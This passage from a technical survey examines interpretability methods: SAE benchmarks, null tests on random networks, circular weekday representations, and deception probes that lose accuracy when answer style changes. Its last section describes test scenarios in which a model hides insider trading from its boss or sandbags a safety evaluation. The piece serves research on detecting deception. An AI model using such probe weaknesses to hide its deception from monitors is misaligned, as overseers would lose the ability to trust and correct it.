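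MCC failed most strikingly on codes that were pure noise, which scored 0.83 when there were half as many codes as samples. With few samples, some random codes will correlate with any factor by chance, and MCC selects the best ones. Joshi and colleagues consider MCC unreliable once the number of codes exceeds about a tenth of the number of samples, a limit that studies of language models often exceed. But this ratio is only a rough guide. Their approximation for the noise score, up to a constant factor, is √(2 log *m* / *n*) for *m* codes and *n* samples. For 4,096 codes and 400 samples this is about 0.20, so an MCC of 0.25 would mean very little, while 0.83 would be well above chance.

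*R*² stayed near zero for noise in every combination tested. It also passed the test with correlated factors, but it gives the same score whether a code separates the factors or mixes them. It can therefore support a claim that information is recoverable from a representation, but not that a particular code or feature corresponds to one concept.

No score fully accounted for redundant factors. Voltage equals current times resistance, so a representation that omits voltage but keeps the other two has lost no information. *R*² and DCI-D could account for redundancy when a factor depended on one other factor, but no score did when a factor depended on two others. Whether voltage counts as missing depends on how someone chose to describe the circuit. Anyone who tried to list the true concepts inside a language model would face the same difficulty.

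### Networks with nothing to find

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. The researchers had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared predictive by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks produces similar false discoveries, and that correcting for the number of tests removes only the easy cases.

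The harder cases arise because a random network's activations can contain information about its input. The network gives each word an arbitrary but consistent vector, so the average of the vectors for a film review retains traces of which words the review contains. A linear probe trained on labelled reviews can learn to associate the trace of "awful" with negative reviews. The probe will do much better than guessing, even though the network itself has learned nothing about sentiment.

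The paper addresses this by running the same analysis on many random versions of the network and counting how many match or beat the trained one. If *k* of *B* random networks do, the *p*-value is (1 + *k*)/(1 + *B*). With 100 random networks, the smallest possible *p*-value is about 0.01. The paper applies this test to linear probes on two small language models, BERT and Pythia-160M.

| What the probe predicts | Model | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with random networks |
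|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | Every layer is much better | No layer is distinguishable |
| A word's part of speech | BERT | Every layer is better | Only the middle layers are better |
| A place's latitude and longitude | Pythia-160M | Already much better at the input | The final layers are better |

The geographical result still holds, but the effect is smaller than it first appears. The random networks in this test kept the trained model's input embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. A probe on these embeddings alone reached an *R*² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after they passed through random layers. The trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones, although by the end the difference was about 25 times the random networks' standard deviation. Most of the geographical information was therefore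 already in the embeddings, and there is strong evidence that the trained layers add a small amount.

The sentiment result means that the probe's accuracy is poor evidence that BERT learned to represent sentiment. It does not establish that BERT has no such representation, because the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers and a test with more data might have detected it. People could also still use the probe to sort reviews, so a detection claim can hold even when a meaning claim may not. If a probe for evaluation awareness did no better on a trained model than on random ones, it might be responding to phrases that are common in tests, and its score would be no evidence that the model had recognised that it was being tested.

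An older check keeps the trained network and randomises the labels. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks, in which each word gets an arbitrary label that it keeps wherever it appears, so a probe can solve the task only by memorising the labels. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A flexible probe can score highly on both, and its success on the real task may then be due more to its own capacity than to the model. Control tasks help detect probes that can learn almost anything, a different problem from the one random networks reveal, which is that the information was already in the input.

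Sparse autoencoders also do poorly on null tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2025 finding by Heap and colleagues that SAEs produce apparently interpretable features even when the transformer has random weights. This is less surprising if a random network keeps traces of individual words, since a feature active on one word will look meaningful to anyone reading its examples. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) kept the trained transformer and replaced the SAE's learned features with random ones. According to Chanin's summary in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), the random features matched trained SAEs on three common tests: automated explanations of features, probing with a few features, and editing the model's behaviour. A good result on any of these tests is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has learned the model's own concepts, unless the SAE clearly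 beats a random baseline.

An explanation that passes a null test may still be one of several that fit the evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example small enough to check by hand. A network copies an input, 0 or 1, to two internal units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Switching off B leaves the output correct, which suggests that A alone produces it. Switching off A also leaves the output correct, which suggests that B alone produces it. The two explanations are equally simple, so preferring the simplest one does not help. A researcher can resolve the ambiguity by setting A to 1 while the input is 0. The output becomes 1, which shows that A affects it, and the same experiment on B shows that B does too. The researcher knows which experiments to run on this small network, but finding them is an open problem in a large network, which has many backup routes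 that may operate only in some contexts.

### Whether the scores repeat

A score that changes when someone repeats the measurement can support only a weak conclusion. This is a particular concern for the names researchers give to SAE features. In the usual automated method, one language model reads text examples that activate a feature and writes an explanation. Another model uses the explanation to predict where the feature will be active, and the accuracy of those predictions is the feature's score.

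*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tests how much these scores depend on incidental choices. The researchers took about 250 features from SAEs on each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and varied the body of text, the random sample of examples, the model that wrote the explanation, and the explanation's wording. They used four versions of the score, including simulation, in which a model predicts how active the feature is on each token, and detection, in which a model sorts passages by whether they activate the feature.

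To summarise the results, van der Ben and colleagues used the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features).

The variance within features is how much a single feature's score changes from one repetition to the next. An ICC near 1 means the scores reliably distinguish features, and an ICC near 0 means almost all the variation is noise. Simulation had an ICC of 0.86 on Pythia and 0.93 on Apertus when only the wording of the explanation changed, but about zero on both models (−0.02 and −0.05) when the random sample of examples changed. Detection was the most stable version overall, but its ICC was still only 0.18 and 0.07 when the sample changed.

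A low ICC can also arise because the features differ so little in quality that even slight noise obscures the differences. Either way, the scores are unreliable for choosing between features. Two random lists of ten features out of 250 would share 0.4 features on average. When van der Ben and colleagues drew a new sample of examples, the overlap between the old and new top tens was close to or below that level for three of the four versions of the score, including simulation and detection. A safety team that monitored the ten features with the best explanations might therefore pick an almost entirely different ten if it repeated the procedure.

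The average detection score on Pythia varied only between 0.655 and 0.688 across four bodies of text, which concealed much larger changes in the scores of individual features. Some of these changes may be legitimate, since a feature for programming terms should behave differently on Wikipedia and on computer code. But the rankings were also unstable between two collections of general web text, where specialisation is a less likely explanation. The wording of the explanations stayed similar even when their scores changed substantially, so comparing the wording would not have revealed the problem either.

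SAE design affected the scores less than the incidental choices did. For simulation on Pythia, the random sample alone accounted for 59% of the variance, and the design accounted for less than 7%. A small difference between two designs in separate papers may therefore reflect only different evaluation procedures.

Chanin ran each benchmark in SAEBench, a widely used set of SAE benchmarks, five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. The amount of noise differed widely between benchmarks. Sparse probing trains a classifier on only a few SAE features, and in a version with 113 datasets its accuracy varied by about 0.2% of its average value. The average explanation score varied by 0.5%, which fits the finding that averages are much steadier than individual features. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) was far noisier, with its score varying by 23% at one common setting. TPP switches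 off the features most closely tied to one category, such as a profession, and checks whether this harms the classifier for that category more than the classifiers for related ones.

Chanin then compared four similar SAE designs, training each from three random starting points. Only seven of the 34 measures showed differences between the designs that were clearly larger than chance would explain, and four of those seven measured only how well the SAE rebuilt the activations. On nine measures, a different design scored best in each of the three runs. If a researcher had trained each design only once, the best design on any of these measures would have depended mostly on the random seed.

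A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. Scores on two benchmarks, TPP and Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. SCR starts with a deliberately biased classifier, trained for instance on data where all the doctors are men, and measures how much of the bias disappears when a researcher switches off the features related to gender. Both scores fell over training when the researcher switched off 500 features. At SCR's standard setting of ten features, its score also fell for two of four SAEs.

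Chanin tested the scores on artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions. He trained 35 SAEs on them and measured how closely each SAE's directions matched the true ones. Sparse probing agreed fairly well with this measure, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 on tasks involving features the SAEs could be expected to learn. However, it could not distinguish good SAEs from better ones. On the simplest tasks, almost every SAE had an accuracy above 99%, while the average cosine similarity between its directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. TPP had a correlation of about zero at its standard setting. SCR had a correlation of 0.65 at its standard setting but −0.64 with 500 features switched off. Even at the standard setting, SCR ranked a perfect SAE that Chanin built from the true directions below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

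### What small and artificial networks leave open

These tests can refute a general assumption, such as that the directions with the most variance contain everything important, but they cannot show how often it fails in a large language model. The bracket-matching models had activations of only 32 numbers and a task with one exact solution. In the code experiment, the problem was smaller for predictions that could draw on many local clues, which are common in ordinary text. But Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time, and expect that simplifying a chain of components could make the errors worse. Their results therefore do not show whether the problem grows or shrinks with scale.

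Artificial activations also have the structure that their designer gave them. Chanin's are sums of straight directions, so his test cannot show how a benchmark behaves when a model represents a concept as a curve. Joshi and colleagues wrote their codes as formulas, which isolates the faults of a score but leaves out any quirks that training produces. There is little reason to trust a benchmark on a real model if it fails on such simple material, and it may fail on a real model even if it succeeds in these tests.

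The results from random networks are limited in a different way, because they come from BERT and Pythia-160M, which are tiny by current standards. A larger model might build a representation of sentiment that clearly goes beyond the information a random network passes through. Researchers can settle this by running the test on a larger model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that some null tests, such as shuffling the labels or randomising a single block of layers, need no retraining and no more computation than one pass through the network.

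More tests of this kind will not easily provide correct labels for the concepts that matter most to safety. The designer of a bracket task knows the correct depth of every bracket, and Chanin knew which artificial features were active. Researchers studying a deployed language model can label whether a statement is false or whether a prompt comes from a test, but those labels describe the text and the situation. They don't show whether the model intended to deceive or recognised the test, and experiments on brackets, bit strings or random weights cannot show that either.

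## Curved and multi-dimensional representations in language models

Researchers have found that language models represent the days of the week in a circle. Weekdays are useful for testing simplified measurements because everyone agrees on which day a sentence mentions and which day comes next. But researchers disagree about what the circle means, which shows that a detailed picture of a model's geometry can mislead just as a crude one can.

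### Circles of weekdays and months

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) looks for features that need more than one dimension. Any two unrelated features fill a plane when plotted together, so the paper first defines what counts as such a feature. It calls a feature reducible if rotating and shifting its coordinates can split it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent in this way, and dog breeds might never be active together if each breed has its own direction. A circle cannot be split in either way, because knowing one coordinate always narrows down the other, however the axes are rotated.

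Real activations never meet such a definition exactly, so Engels and colleagues used two scores. The separability index measures how much information one coordinate gives about the other, after rotating the activations to make this amount as small as possible. The mixture index is the largest share of the activations that fits in a narrow band around a single line. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

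To find candidates, the researchers grouped SAE features that pointed in similar directions and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. They reasoned that an SAE would cover a two-dimensional feature with many similar directions, because the sparsity penalty discourages activating two features at once. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the ones for weekdays, months and years of the 20th century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on the two scores combined, and each formed a circle in calendar order. Mistral 7B also had circles for weekdays and months. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components, because the first reflected how strongly the group was active, so a standard chart of the first two components would have shown them from the side.

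Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles to answer prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, about the chance level, so a model can have the circles without being able to do the arithmetic.

In the two models that could do the task, the researchers edited the activation at the day's name, moving its position on the circle to that of another day. They replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the prompts, so that no other information about the original day could affect the answer. In early layers, this pushed the model towards the new day's answer almost as strongly as replacing the entire activation did. The plane from the SAE worked nearly as well as one fitted directly to the activations,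 and it transferred better between layers. When they applied the layer-8 planes to layer 6 of Mistral, the SAE's plane made the model clearly prefer the new answer, while the directly fitted plane left the old and new answers about equally likely.

This is good evidence that the plane holds the information about the day that these models use, but weaker evidence that they add angles, as a clock hand does. Engels and colleagues also tried positions throughout the plane, inside and outside the circle, and found that the answer depended on the angle. However, they recorded only the top answer at each position. With seven possible answers, the plane would divide into wedges whether the model treats the angle as continuous or rounds it to the nearest day.

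The researchers noticed that the activations clustered at seven points on the circle, one for each day, with nothing in between. To test whether the model could also represent times between these points, they gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The activation for the early phrase lay a little towards Sunday and the one for the late phrase a little towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously.

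### A ring or seven spokes

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, tested this suggestion, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. They averaged the activations for each day and drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages, as earlier researchers had done. Only those seven points come from data. The rest of the curve is interpolated, so the curve alone doesn't show whether the model ever uses the points in between or whether they represent anything in the model.

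Their first test relied on earlier findings that a model's normal activations tend to lie in stable regions, where a small push has little effect on later layers. They moved an activation in layer 2 around the curve in equal steps and measured the effect of each step on layer 28. Steps between days had more effect than steps at the days, by a factor of 3.7 in Llama, 6.7 in Mistral-7B, and 1.3 in GPT-2 XL. In Llama, the stable regions extended inwards and outwards from the circle like the spokes of a wheel.

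This test alone is not conclusive. When the researchers measured sensitivity to pushes in every direction, the contrast shrank to 1.12 in Llama and disappeared in GPT-2 XL (1.01). Part of the pattern also came from the output vocabulary, which has names for the seven days but not for points between them. Excluding those names weakened the pattern but did not remove it. Gupta and colleagues also caution that low sensitivity may not reliably identify normal activations.

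The stronger evidence comes from looking for inputs that would put an activation between two days, most obviously the time of day. For sentences that gave a time and a day, 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the weekday circle. The small shifts that Engels and colleagues had seen also appeared, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were at least 44 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

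Gupta and colleagues also changed the activation in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and measured the hour the model predicted. Moving the activation halfway to the next day along the curve changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A push of the same size in a direction outside the curve, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore had a usable representation of the time of day outside the weekday circle.

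Uncertainty about the day is another candidate. One prompt read "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." If points between the days represented uncertainty, a more even split should have moved the activation around the circle from one day towards the other. Instead, activations moved inwards along one day's spoke, and their distance from the centre was 21 to 27% smaller at an even split than when the prompt was certain. For days two or three apart, the activations formed two groups, one on each spoke. Averaging the two groups would have produced a point between the spokes where there were hardly any activations. (Neighbouring days were too close together for the groups to separate cleanly.)

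In ordinary text, activations for the seven weekdays form distinct clusters around the circle once the effect of the preceding text is removed. In nearly 33,000 web passages that ended in a weekday, activations for the same day were scattered by about 0.65 of the circle's radius, which seemed to fill the gaps between neighbouring days, spaced 0.90 apart. Gupta and colleagues then replaced the final word of each passage with each of the seven days and subtracted the average of the seven activations, which reduced the scatter to 0.23. Most of the scatter had come from the preceding text, which shifted all seven days together without rotating the circle.

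In the two studies, a single line through the circle of days hides their order, while a smooth curve restores the order but adds intermediate states that the model seems not to use. Suppose a safety team averaged a model's activations for honest, evasive and deceptive answers and drew a curve through the three averages. A new activation halfway between "honest" and "evasive" would look like mild evasion, but the curve would not be evidence that the model has such a state.

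Interventions on the circle still changed the models' answers, and Gupta and colleagues do not claim that the circle is an illusion. They cite a 2026 finding by Feucht and colleagues that a model can arrange a cyclic concept in a circle without using the circle to calculate. Gupta and colleagues' conclusion covers only weekdays, which take seven discrete values, so it may not hold for concepts that vary continuously, such as colour.

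### What a list of features leaves out

Whether a concept forms a ring or separate states also affects how an SAE should describe it. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two ways an SAE can capture a manifold. In global capture, a small group of features spans the space that contains the curve. The same features are active at every point, and their relative strengths give the position. In local capture, the tiling described earlier, each feature covers one region. Both can reconstruct the activations accurately, so a low reconstruction error does not show which one the SAE has learned.

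The researchers first trained SAEs on artificial mixtures of 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals. Global capture worked best when the SAE used about four active features per input. SAEs with fewer active features broke each shape into separate pieces, while those with more spread each shape over many redundant features. The researchers then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, allowing 64, 128 or 256 active features. On average, the SAEs needed far more features to rebuild a concept's curve than the curve had dimensions. All five types had this problem, which suggests that it isn't specific to one SAE design.

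In most of the SAEs, some features for calendar years responded to the last digit, becoming active every ten years, and others carried information about the decade. For 1987, a list of active features might include "years ending in 7" and "the 1980s". Both labels would be accurate, but a reader couldn't tell from them that the model places 1987 next to 1988, or that it has a continuous representation of years at all. Strengthening just one of these features might also push the activation off the curve, which Bhalla and colleagues suggest is one reason steering with single features often works badly.

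Curved representations may also explain why SAE dictionaries are unstable. Two SAEs trained from different starting points may divide the same curve at different places, so their features will not match even if both descriptions are valid. A missing feature would then be poor evidence that a model has changed. Curvature also makes it harder to show that a model does not represent something. If a model represented its suspicion of being tested along a curve, a feature labelled "evaluation awareness" might cover only part of the curve and stay inactive when the suspicion was weaker or stronger.

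Researchers can try to reassemble the pieces, but they need to know which features belong together. Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of grouping features, using the top three features for each of three concepts: colours, weekdays and temperature. Cosine similarity, which Engels and colleagues had used, failed to recover the three groups because features that cover different parts of a curve can point in quite different directions. Two methods based on which features are active together worked best. One of them, an Ising model borrowed from physics, estimates how strongly one feature being active raises or lowers the chance that another is active, after allowing for how often each is active. Negative links help with grouping because two features that cover separate parts of the same curve will rarely be active together.

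Cosine similarity can miss curves, but the test covered only nine features, and cosine similarity did find the weekday circle in GPT-2, so it may not miss them consistently. When applied to a whole SAE, the Ising method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group nobody had looked for, representing the degree of measurement error in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still regard such regrouping as an unreliable workaround, because many features have mixed roles.

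A list of separate features distorts some concepts more than others. If Gupta and colleagues are right about weekdays, a dictionary with one feature per day comes close to the model's seven states and loses only their order. The same kind of dictionary for age or temperature would add boundaries that the model may not have.

### Steering across a curve and along it

A straight line between two points on a curve does not follow the curve. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the line from Monday to Tuesday is 0.10 from the circle, but the midpoint of the line from Monday to Thursday is 0.78 from it, close to the centre. Steering a model along the longer line may therefore put it in a state that it would not normally reach.

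In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared moving Llama 3.1 8B's activations in a straight line with moving them along a curve. They used questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What is four months after January?" For each concept, they fitted one curve to the activations in layer 28 and another to the model's normal output probabilities. They then moved activations from one value to another in 50 steps by each route and added up how far the outputs strayed from the output curve, so a lower total means the outputs stayed closer to normal. Separately, they checked how well distances between activations predicted distances between outputs.

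| Task | Departure from normal outputs, straight line | Departure, along the curve | Correlation with output distance, straight line | Correlation, along the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.71 | 0.999 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.36 | 0.999 |

On average, the straight route departed 2.8 times as far from normal outputs as the curved one. Along the curve, the most probable answer moved through the values in order, such as from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. On the straight route, it tended to jump between non-neighbouring values, and sometimes unrelated words became more probable than any of the days or months. The researchers also ran the test in reverse, searching for activations that made the outputs follow the output curve. The paths they found were closer to the activation curve than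 straight lines were, although the match was far from exact, particularly for ages.

These results show that the choice of route matters, but they are weaker evidence about the points between values. The output curve is a smooth line through averages, so for weekdays, what counts as a normal output between Tuesday and Wednesday is partly an assumption. The choice of layer matters too. Layer 28 is close to the output, where a gradual change in the activation leads almost directly to a gradual change in the answer. When Gupta and colleagues used the same kind of prompt but steered the day's name at layer 2, the answers changed in steps. Smooth steering near the output is therefore compatible with seven discrete states in earlier layers.

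A concept with real intermediate values avoids part of this difficulty. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution and had it predict the next one. After about 100 numbers, its predictions closely matched the distribution. As the mean went from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, with the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations traced a curve. The researchers could therefore measure the activations for a mean of 500 rather than guess where they would lie.

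The researchers then steered the model's estimate from 300 towards 700. When the straight route had brought the average prediction to 500, the predictions were much too spread out, while following the curve kept the spread closer to 100. The straight route therefore changed the model's apparent confidence, which the researchers wanted to keep fixed, as well as its estimate. However, a wide spread is not abnormal in itself. When the numbers in a list switched abruptly from a mean of 300 to 700, the model's predictions also widened without steering, and took about 300 tokens to narrow again.

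### When a straight line is good enough

One way to predict the error from using a straight line is to divide the distance between two points along the manifold by the straight-line distance between them. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle, this ratio is 1.03 for neighbouring days, 1.15 for days two apart and 1.38 for days three apart. A ratio close to 1 means the two routes almost coincide, even if the whole shape is strongly curved.

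Xu, Xu and Wu (2026), in *PersonaManifold*, used a ratio of this kind to study personas, the characters a model adopts when its instructions describe them. They gave about 2,000 descriptions to each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, asked each persona 40 questions, and averaged the activations. They measured distance along the manifold by linking each persona to its nearest neighbours and finding the shortest path through the links. They then compared how well this path distance and straight-line distance predicted whether two personas would behave alike. In Llama-3.1-8B, straight-line distance was right in 62.1% of comparisons and path distance in 68.2%. Across the models, path distance improved accuracy by 11 to 12 percentage points for the quarter of pairs with the highest ratios, but by only 1 to 1.5 points for the quarter with the lowest.

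Steering showed the same pattern. Xu and colleagues had Llama play characters partway between two personas, using 50 pairs with high ratios. Character consistency, measured by the average similarity between replies, was 0.58 on the straight route and 0.72 on the curved one. Personality scores moved in the intended direction on 0.52 of steps on the straight route and 0.69 on the curved one. For pairs with low ratios, the two routes performed about equally well. As a rule of thumb, the researchers recommend the curved route when the ratio exceeds 1.2, as it did for about 60% of random pairs.

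Their ratio reflects more than curvature. The path distance gives more weight to directions in which nearby personas rarely differ, so the two distances can differ even in a flat space. Weighting directions by their variance, without a curved path, raised accuracy in Llama from 62.1% to 64.3%. More than a third of the total gain therefore came from a linear correction, similar to the covariance correction that improves a linear probe.

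*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports ratios well above 1 for four concepts more closely related to safety: power-seeking, wealth-seeking, self-awareness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). These ratios are harder to interpret. An autoencoder compresses the activations into a shorter code, and the researchers divide a path length that reflects distances between activations by the straight-line distance between codes. Unless the two distances are first put on a common scale, an autoencoder that merely stretched a flat space to three times its size would produce a ratio of 3. The method also lengthens paths through regions where several autoencoders disagree, so uncertainty can raise the ratio.

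Their synthetic test is clearer because they set the curvature themselves. They placed two classes of points on patches of a sphere and compared straight steering with a curved method. The curved method's advantage grew with the curvature, and on the most curved spheres its points strayed about a third as far from the surface as those from straight steering. They also report that the curved method did better than straight steering in two small language models. Together with the persona results, this supports using straight steering when the two values are close together or the surface between them is nearly flat.

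Reading a value from an activation is easier than moving the activation to a new value. Sarfati and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell the nine means apart, and its accuracy ranged from 87% in the first layer to 99% in the last, even though the means lie on a curve. The classifier used a separate set of weights for each mean, so it did not need one direction to represent them all. Flattening the curve may therefore matter little for claims about detecting values that researchers have labelled. It is a bigger problem when someone treats distance along the line as the amount of a concept, steers between distant values, or takes a low score as proof that every form of the concept is absent.

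A linear probe can also lose accuracy when the inputs move to another part of the curve. A probe trained to separate a mean of 300 from one of 350 did worse on pairs of means further along the curve, even though another linear probe could separate those pairs well. A sycophancy probe trained on neutral answers and mild flattery might fail on extreme flattery for the same reason, if models represent sycophancy along a curve. Wurgaft and colleagues leave open the geometry of sycophancy, refusal and persuasion, because their tasks involved only concepts that appear directly in the model's answer.

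## How deception and harm detectors perform on new data

Safety teams want deception detectors mainly to catch deception that nobody has foreseen, so the detectors have to work on inputs unlike their training data. Linear probes for deception are close to perfect on new examples from the dataset they were trained on, but on other datasets their AUROC ranges from nearly 1 to far below 0.5, the score for random guessing.

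### How researchers build and test a deception probe

Many recent probes follow a method that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published in 2025 in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), which builds on the method, describes it. The training data consists of simple factual statements, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal. Each statement appears twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The researchers insert the statement as the model's reply instead of having the model write it, record the activations at each token, and train a logistic regression to tell which instruction came before it. They leave out the last five tokens so that the probe uses only activations from before the statement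 turns out to be true or false. Because both copies have the same text, the probe can only use the instruction's effect on the activations to distinguish them.

Apollo then tested the probe on much more complex material. In one scenario, a model acting as a trading bot receives an inside tip, decides whether to trade on it against company policy, and later has to tell its boss whether it had inside information. In another, the model deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). The probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on datasets like these, which is impressive for a classifier trained on simple factual statements. But it also flagged some honest replies, and Natarajan and colleagues report that it often flagged fiction and role-play in later work by Parrack and colleagues. The probe may partly detect departures from plain factual statements, which occur in both lies and stories.

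### A change of style

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026), a single-author preprint, measured how well probes detect deception and how the activations are arranged. Kumar tested four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once when instructed to be honest and once when instructed to give a false answer. Kumar trained a probe on the activation at the last token of each answer, then tested it on answers in eight styles absent from its training data, including slang, poetry and sarcasm. Kumar produced these answers by adding a sentence to the instruction, such as "Respond entirely in the style of a pirate."

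| AUROC | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full linear probe, original style | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Full linear probe, average of eight new styles | 0.652 | 0.759 | 0.609 | 0.485 |
| Top principal component only, original style | 0.609 | 0.661 | 0.804 | 0.672 |
| Top five principal components, original style | 0.908 | 0.981 | 0.938 | 0.990 |

In the 27B model, every style reduced the probe to roughly chance, with AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.54. Kumar attributes this to larger models following style instructions more faithfully, which removes the superficial cues the probe had learned. This doesn't explain why the 1B model's probe did worse than the 4B model's, since the 1B model follows style instructions poorly.

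Kumar then retrained the probes for the 4B and 27B models on the original answers plus answers in four of the styles. The retrained probes reached average AUROCs of 0.979 (4B) and 0.983 (27B) on the other four styles. Kumar concludes that the collapse came from narrow training data rather than from anything about large models.

The evidence for this is weaker than it appears from those figures, because the second experiment used layer 34 of the 27B model instead of layer 27. At layer 34, a probe with no style training already averaged 0.921 on the four held-out styles, compared with 0.485 at layer 27. Style training raised that average by only another 0.062, so most of the recovery came with the change of layer. Probes at both layers were almost perfect on the original style, so a developer who tested only on that style would have had no reason to prefer layer 34.

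Kumar's probe was detecting the instruction to deceive, or a state that the instruction produced, whether or not the model went on to lie. Between 29% and 41% of the answers labelled deceptive may not have been lies, because the model gave the correct answer despite the instruction. A perfect lie detector would score these like honest answers, so it would rank them above honest ones only half the time. Its measured AUROC would be between 0.59 + 0.41/2 and 0.71 + 0.29/2, or about 0.80 to 0.86. Kumar's probe reached at least 0.998 on these correct answers as well as on the successful lies. Its near-perfect score on this dataset is therefore evidence that it is not a lie detector, though it might help a company notice that a model is operating under deceptive instructions.

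### Whether geometry explains the failures

The top principal component's low scores show that the direction along which activations vary most is not the best one for detecting deceptive instructions. Kumar took these scores as grounds to reject the hypothesis that a single direction represents deception. But the full probe is also a single direction, since it is one weighted sum, and it scored at least 0.998. The direction of greatest variation was also not the best one to use in the bit-string network and the invented refusal example.

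Kumar also looked for a subspace that holds the difference between deception and honesty. Kumar subtracted each honest activation from its deceptive counterpart, ran PCA on the differences, and counted the components that were larger than chance would produce, estimating chance by randomly flipping the signs of the differences 1,000 times. No component passed this test in any dataset, although probes on the same activations were almost perfect.

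The preprint's explanation is that the signal is spread over many directions, each too weak to pass the test alone. This is possible in principle. In the Gaussian model used earlier, 50 independent dimensions with an AUROC of 0.60 each would together reach 0.96.

However, the test could hardly have found a subspace even if one existed. Suppose every deceptive activation differed from its honest counterpart by exactly (1, 0). This would be a perfect deception direction, but PCA measures spread around the average, so it would find no variation among these identical differences. Flipping about half the signs to estimate chance would create a large spread along the same direction, and the real data would fall below the chance level. More generally, flipping signs leaves the squares and products of each difference's coordinates unchanged, while subtracting a consistent average can only reduce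 the spread. If Kumar's PCA did not subtract the average, the real and flipped data would give identical results. The reported figures fit this account, since the largest real component was between 0.80 and 1.00 times the chance threshold and never above it. The failure to find a subspace is therefore very weak evidence that none exists.

The better evidence about geometry comes from testing each probe on other kinds of deception. Kumar had two more datasets, one of role-played deception and one of answers that contradict the model's own beliefs. In the 27B model, the probe trained on factual questions had an AUROC of 0.460 on role-play and 0.147 on contradicted beliefs. Retraining the probes at the layer that worked best for the new dataset did not help on average. Kumar concludes that large models represent different kinds of deception in separate regions, so that no universal probe is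 possible. (The exact size of the effect is uncertain, because the individual transfer results for the 27B model average 0.42, while the analysis of layers gives an average of 0.60 for what should be the same quantity.)

Probes can transfer poorly even without separate regions. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the best detectors for two datasets were 97 degrees apart even though the concept's direction was the same in both. Extra noise alone can only push an AUROC towards 0.5, so for a score as low as 0.147, the difference between the two classes along the probe's weights must have changed sign. This could happen either because the model represents the two kinds of deception in opposite ways or because a superficial cue goes with deception in one dataset and honesty in the other. Kumar suspects that probes trained on narrow data rely on cues such as hedging and shorter answers. If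 lies were shorter than honest answers in training and longer in the new dataset, a probe that relied on length would rank them backwards.

### From one kind of lie to another

Natarajan and colleagues tested transfer more widely, using Gemma 2 9B and ten datasets of the model's own replies. They first trained 2,000 probes that differed in instruction pair, factual statements, layer and method of choosing tokens. The instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, the layer for 2.7% and the factual statements for 2.5%. Layer choice mattered far more for Kumar's 27B probe, but Natarajan and colleagues tried only three layers.

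They then wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as white lies, concealment, forgery and bluffing. Apollo's default pair gave an average AUROC of 0.689 across the ten datasets. The best single probe, which the researchers chose using small samples from three of the datasets, averaged 0.721. Picking the best of the 16 specialised probes for each dataset raised the average to 0.797.

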